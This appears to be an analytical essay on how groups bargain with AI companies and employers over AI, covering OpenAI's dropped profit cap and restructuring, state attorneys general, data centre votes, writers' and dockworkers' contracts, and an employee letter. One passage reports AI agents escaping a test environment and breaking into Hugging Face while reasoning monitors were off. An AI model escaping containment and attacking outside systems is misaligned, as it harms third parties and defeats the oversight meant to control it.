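While its power was still growing, OpenAI (2019) promised to limit how much investors could receive if it succeeded. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected lower caps in later rounds. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create far more value than it would owe to investors and employees, so most of the gains would go to the nonprofit.

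The promise was weak in two ways. OpenAI reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes", so the cap was a concession it could revoke from the start. The nonprofit's board, which was supposed to enforce the cap, also controlled the company and could agree to drop it.

OpenAI changed the terms of its profit cap several times. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, later investors each negotiated their own cap, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was a single-digit multiple of the investment. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would let the cap rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

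In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap altogether. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI (2025)). He also told reporters that a more conventional structure would make it easier to raise capital and buy other companies (Fortune (2025)).

Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers were blunter with California's attorney general. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the company's existing structure, and that the money it did raise depended on changing that structure soon. They added that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year and Google $75 billion. The Information reported that the changes would satisfy a commitment OpenAI had made to investors such as SoftBank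 the previous autumn.

Altman's argument about competition is not very convincing by itself. If competition kept returns modest, a high cap would cost investors nothing, and there would be little reason to remove it. The argument makes more sense for the later investors, whose caps were apparently low enough to matter even if OpenAI did only moderately well. The fundraising argument is stronger and fits the competitive pressure that Drago and Laine describe.

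### What replaced the cap

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company when the restructuring closed in October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued this stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

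Whether this was a good trade depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the capped investors and employees could have claimed at most $1 trillion in total.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26 percent of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
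| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

(The table leaves out the warrant, later share issues and a smaller capped stake that the nonprofit already had.)

Stock leaves the nonprofit better off than the profit cap would have if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but much worse off if OpenAI becomes overwhelmingly rich. The warrant narrows that gap, but OpenAI has said only that it would bring "significant additional equity". The cap was therefore worth most if OpenAI became overwhelmingly rich, which is also when the public would have the least power to demand anything.

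There is a reasonable case for the stock. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) emphasises that the foundation now has access to large resources before AGI arrives, and announces plans to spend $25 billion on health and on protection against AI risks. OpenAI also says that all its shareholders own the same type of ordinary stock, so a change that cheated the foundation might cheat other investors too. The stake is probably harder to take away than the cap was. But the foundation's directors decide how to use the money, and the public does not elect them.

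### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI first planned to remove the nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Humanity therefore had a single negotiator who could go to court, which solved the collective action problem for this one deal.

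The timing also helped the two officials. OpenAI wanted them not to object to its restructuring. Its investors had made their money conditional on the restructuring, and a long lawsuit could have delayed both.

Jennings and Bonta mostly obtained rules about who controls the company. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When those directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop a model's release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second foundation director had to be independent of that board.

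The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the enforcement terms. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI must publish a yearly report on its mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a sale of control or a change of the company's mission.

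After receiving notice, however, the attorney general could not simply veto the change and would have three weeks to find legal grounds for stopping it. The foundation's control also lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may decide to give up. The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control but not its claim to unlimited profits. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's list of conditions mentions the profit cap, and the memorandum excludes any understanding not written in it.

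LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports that a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. There was a precedent in Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit that gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations after moving assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. An independent owner would have had less reason to excuse OpenAI, but might not have controlled it.

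### The first year of enforcement

OpenAI's safety committee has used some of its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit brought by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk that the committee had twice formally asked for delays to models and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of the restructuring, reported this testimony but found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

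The same review describes a serious failure at OpenAI, which disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The monitors that were supposed to read the models' reasoning had not been running on those tests. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee had heard about earlier warning signs.

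OpenAI appointed the second independent director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, on 9 September. According to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, this was about six weeks before the deadline and meant that two of the foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI complied with the clause, but the other nine directors sit on both boards and so still have to supervise themselves.

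California and Delaware also responded to the Hugging Face attack. California served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Delaware had served one too by early November (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026)). In mid-November California sued, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026)).

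These actions suggest that the attorneys general are still willing to confront OpenAI after approving its plans. They are weaker evidence for the 2025 agreement itself, since a state can sue a company for deception or public nuisance without such an agreement.

The attorneys general had more influence over OpenAI's structure than over its daily decisions, because they could threaten to block a restructuring in advance but learn about daily decisions later. OpenAI changed its plan for the nonprofit within months. A lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack can bring penalties or new safeguards, but it comes after the harm.

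The deal is also hard to reopen. In May 2026 a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit it because of evidence from the Musk trial (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). The memorandum's protection against cancellation binds Bonta as well as OpenAI, so he cannot simply end it and demand better terms. But he made his approval conditional on OpenAI's information being accurate, so he might be able to reopen the deal if he could prove that it was not.

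### What voters and legislators have asked for

The attorneys general acted without much pressure from voters, most of whom did not consider AI an important issue. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that AI did not make the top 20 issues in a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose, although in January 2026 it was rising in importance faster than any other issue. When Fox News asked Americans in April to name their most important issue in their own words, at most 1 percent could have said AI.

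Voters rank AI low among their concerns, even though sentiment towards it is broadly negative. Voters in both parties support regulation when pollsters ask about it in general terms, but the parties divide on more specific questions, with Democrats favouring more intervention in the economy. A voter may dislike AI a great deal but still care more about rent or health care, and politicians have less reason to act on a concern that does not decide votes.

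State legislation shows the same lack of urgency. Hall used AI coding agents to collect the AI bills that state legislators had proposed or passed over three years. Most dealt with immediate issues such as child safety and schools. The labour bills were modest and mainly limited how employers could use AI to monitor workers or to decide whom to hire and fire. Democrats concentrated on these limits, while Republicans more often wanted to collect data and plan for changes in the workforce.

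None of the bills included measures for the mass unemployment that some AI executives predict. Hall notes that even Alex Bores, a congressional candidate known for his AI policies, proposed less than Anthropic and OpenAI, which had suggested measures such as public wealth funds. It is odd for the rising party to offer more than the declining party asks for. The companies may be sincere, or they may see little risk in making proposals that no legislature is about to adopt.

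Voters may be waiting for evidence, since people who doubt that a decline is coming have no reason to make sacrifices to guard against it. Hall finds little sign in the employment figures that AI is causing job losses. Recent American graduates now have a slightly higher unemployment rate than workers in general, but their rate overtook the general rate in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

If job losses do come, the political response could extend well beyond the people out of work. Hall cites research by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues, who found that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like them. A worker with a secure job might therefore vote differently after several friends lost theirs. Recent estimates suggest that a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. These estimates come mostly from ordinary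 recessions, so they may not hold if AI makes the economy grow while people lose work. They also describe how voters respond after jobs are lost, when workers would already have lost some of their leverage.

### The data centre votes

Voters have been much less patient about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B, a news organisation, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

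The count probably exaggerates how hostile the whole country is to data centres. Opponents have to collect signatures or persuade a council before a measure gets on the ballot, so votes tend to happen where opposition is already strong. Towns that welcomed a data centre, or never thought about one, are not among the 41.

Voters may not have been bargaining over AI. Opponents mostly cited local concerns about higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. Hall had cited Matthew Yglesias's argument, made before the votes, that people oppose data centres more because they generally dislike nearby construction than because of AI. We could test this by comparing these votes with votes in similar towns on warehouses or factories that needed as much land and water. If voters rejected those just as often, concern about AI would explain little of the opposition.

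People can have more than one motive. Someone who expects AI to take their job may find a higher electricity bill harder to accept. Even a town that objects only to a data center's noise has leverage over AI companies, because the companies need buildings, power and permits to train models.

But the measures amount to little preventive bargaining. A town that refuses a data centre protects its water, but it has used its leverage to block the deal instead of negotiating for a share of AI profits or protection for its workers.

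A single town also has little bargaining power. Suppose companies need 20 sites and 100 towns are suitable. If 41 towns refuse, the companies still have 59 to choose from. Each remaining town can stop a project the industry needs only after 80 have refused. A state that set common terms for all its towns would be in a stronger position, particularly if neighbouring states joined it.

Towns have one unusual advantage, which is that their power rises once a company has built there. The company can take its money elsewhere before it builds, but it can't move the building afterwards. Companies often ask for tax guarantees before they build because they worry that local taxes will rise later. A town could ask for something equally firm in return, such as yearly payments secured against the property, but it would need to get this in writing before it gave the guarantee.

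The refusals may still help the wider public by slowing AI development, but only if the public uses the extra time to secure something. A later vote can also reverse the refusals, and state legislatures can often override local rules.

### Hollywood writers

About 11,500 film and television writers went on strike in May 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. AI could not yet do their jobs, and pay for streaming shows was a larger issue in the strike. But their union, the Writers Guild of America, also asked the studios to agree not to use AI to write or rewrite scripts, treat AI text as source material, or train AI on the writers' work. By the guild's account, the studios rejected all three proposals and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology.

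After a 148-day writers' strike, the studios agreed to limits on AI that went much further than meetings. Under the 2023 contract, AI could not count as a writer, and its output could not reduce a writer's credit or pay. Without this rule, a studio might have generated a rough draft with AI and hired a writer to "adapt" it, which can pay less than writing an original script. Studios also had to tell writers when material came from AI, and could not force them to use AI.

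The writers did not get the ban on training. The guild only reserved the right to argue that training on members' scripts violated the contract or other law. The AI clauses also did not guarantee a set number of jobs, although separate rules set a minimum number of writers for many television shows.

The guild can take a studio that breaks the contract to arbitration, in which a neutral person makes a binding decision. This provides outside enforcement, but only if someone notices the violation. A writer may be unable to tell whether an executive's notes came from an AI model unless the studio discloses it.

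The contract expired on 1 May 2026 and was replaced by a new one that year, so the writers had to bargain over AI again less than three years after their strike, when the models were much better. The 2023 terms bound the studios until the contract expired, but nothing obliged the studios to accept the same terms again.

A short contract can help the weaker side. Nobody in 2023 knew exactly how studios would use AI, and a ten-year contract might have left writers with rules that didn't fit the technology. Renewal helps writers as long as the studios would still lose a lot from a strike. If a strike would no longer hurt them much, the studios could use the next expiry date to seek better terms for themselves.

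### Dockworkers

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts have bargained over automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, broke off contract talks in June 2024, saying that a terminal operator in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process trucks without union labour. On 1 October about 45,000 members went on strike and closed ports from Maine to Texas.

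The strike lasted three days. Employers offered to raise wages by about 62 percent over six years, and the two sides put off the question of automation until January. The union could still threaten a second strike, and President-elect Trump publicly took its side in December. The union and employers settled a week before the January deadline, and members approved the contract in February 2025.

The contract prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those that work without any human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment, but must first settle staffing and job protection with the union. They reportedly must also add one worker for each new semi-automated crane. Disputes can go to arbitration, and federal courts can enforce the contract and the arbitrator's decisions. The contract expires on 30 September 2030.

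These clauses protect the union's leverage as well as its members' jobs, because workers can close a port that needs them to run its cranes. In Chadefaux's terms, the employers have given up some of their future strength. The union had won a ban on full automation in its previous contract, which is one reason it could still stop the ports in 2024.

The protection has drawbacks. Shippers and consumers may pay more if ports are slower to automate, and a small group that can close the ports can get terms that office and shop workers cannot. Cargo could also move to other ports, which would shrink the union's membership even if no employer broke the contract.

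In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union took a different approach, letting employers introduce labour-saving machinery in return for about $29 million over five and a half years. The money paid for early retirement and a guarantee against layoffs. This was a fairly pure case of preventive bargaining, since the union gave up work rules it expected to lose anyway. The deal protected the workers registered at the time very well, but shipping containers later eliminated much of the work, leaving far fewer jobs for the next generation.

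### The AI companies' own employees

The people who build AI may have more immediate leverage than any of these groups. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's employees backed his return, many threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The employees' ability to leave together gave them de facto power over the company, even though the board had de jure power.

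Critics have suggested that OpenAI employees were protecting the value of their shares. OpenAI calls this an "outrageous claim" and says there is no evidence for it. Whatever their motives, the employees were trying to preserve a company that many of them partly owned. Employees who want to slow a company down would have to act against that financial interest.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. The signatories could be among the first people this automation replaces.

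The employees addressed the letter to a government rather than demanding a contract from their employers. This makes sense if they think a company that slowed down alone would only lose to its rivals. It also means the letter binds nobody, and its success depends on a government over which employees have no special power.

Employees could instead bargain with their employers for terms that would still hold when they are needed less, such as a right to report safety problems to an outside body or a rule that people must approve each step in training a stronger model. They are in a good position to do this while a walkout would still stop research. If AI came to do nine-tenths of the work, the same walkout might delay a project by only a few weeks. By then, the companies would also have had time to identify essential employees and pay them to stay.

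### Comparing the results

| Who acted | Their leverage | What they secured | Who can enforce it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attorneys general, 2025 | They could challenge OpenAI's restructuring | Nonprofit control and a safety committee that can stop releases | The attorneys general, through the courts | No end date, but the foundation can give up control |
| Data centre voters, 2026 | Local control over construction | Limits on building | Local governments and courts | Until voters or a state change the rules |
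| Hollywood writers, 2023 | A 148-day strike | Protection of pay and credit when studios use AI | The guild, through arbitration | Until 1 May 2026 |
| Dockworkers, 2025 | A three-day strike and the threat of another | A ban on full automation | The union, through arbitration and the courts | Until 30 September 2030 |
| AI company employees, 2026 | Skills their employers still need | Nothing binding from the letter | Nobody | Not applicable |

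The unions and the attorneys general each had an organisation that could make a deal, and an opponent that needed something by a particular time. OpenAI's investors were waiting for a new structure, and the studios and ports were losing money every day. The general public rarely gets such an opportunity. Elections have set dates, but voters use them to decide many issues at once, and no company needs voters' agreement before automating a job.

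The two unions' bargaining experience also seems to matter. They already had dues-paying members, negotiators with authority, and contracts that expired every few years, so they did not have to organise from nothing when new technology appeared. Most American workers have no union. An accountant or customer service agent who expects AI to replace them may see the problem as clearly as a screenwriter, but has nobody to negotiate for them.

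The main weakness of the union contracts is that they expire. The dockworkers will probably still be able to close the ports when they enter the 2030 talks, because their contract keeps people at the controls until then. Writers have less assurance that they will keep their bargaining power, because a studio can follow every rule on credit and disclosure while making fewer shows, which leaves it needing fewer writers who could strike.
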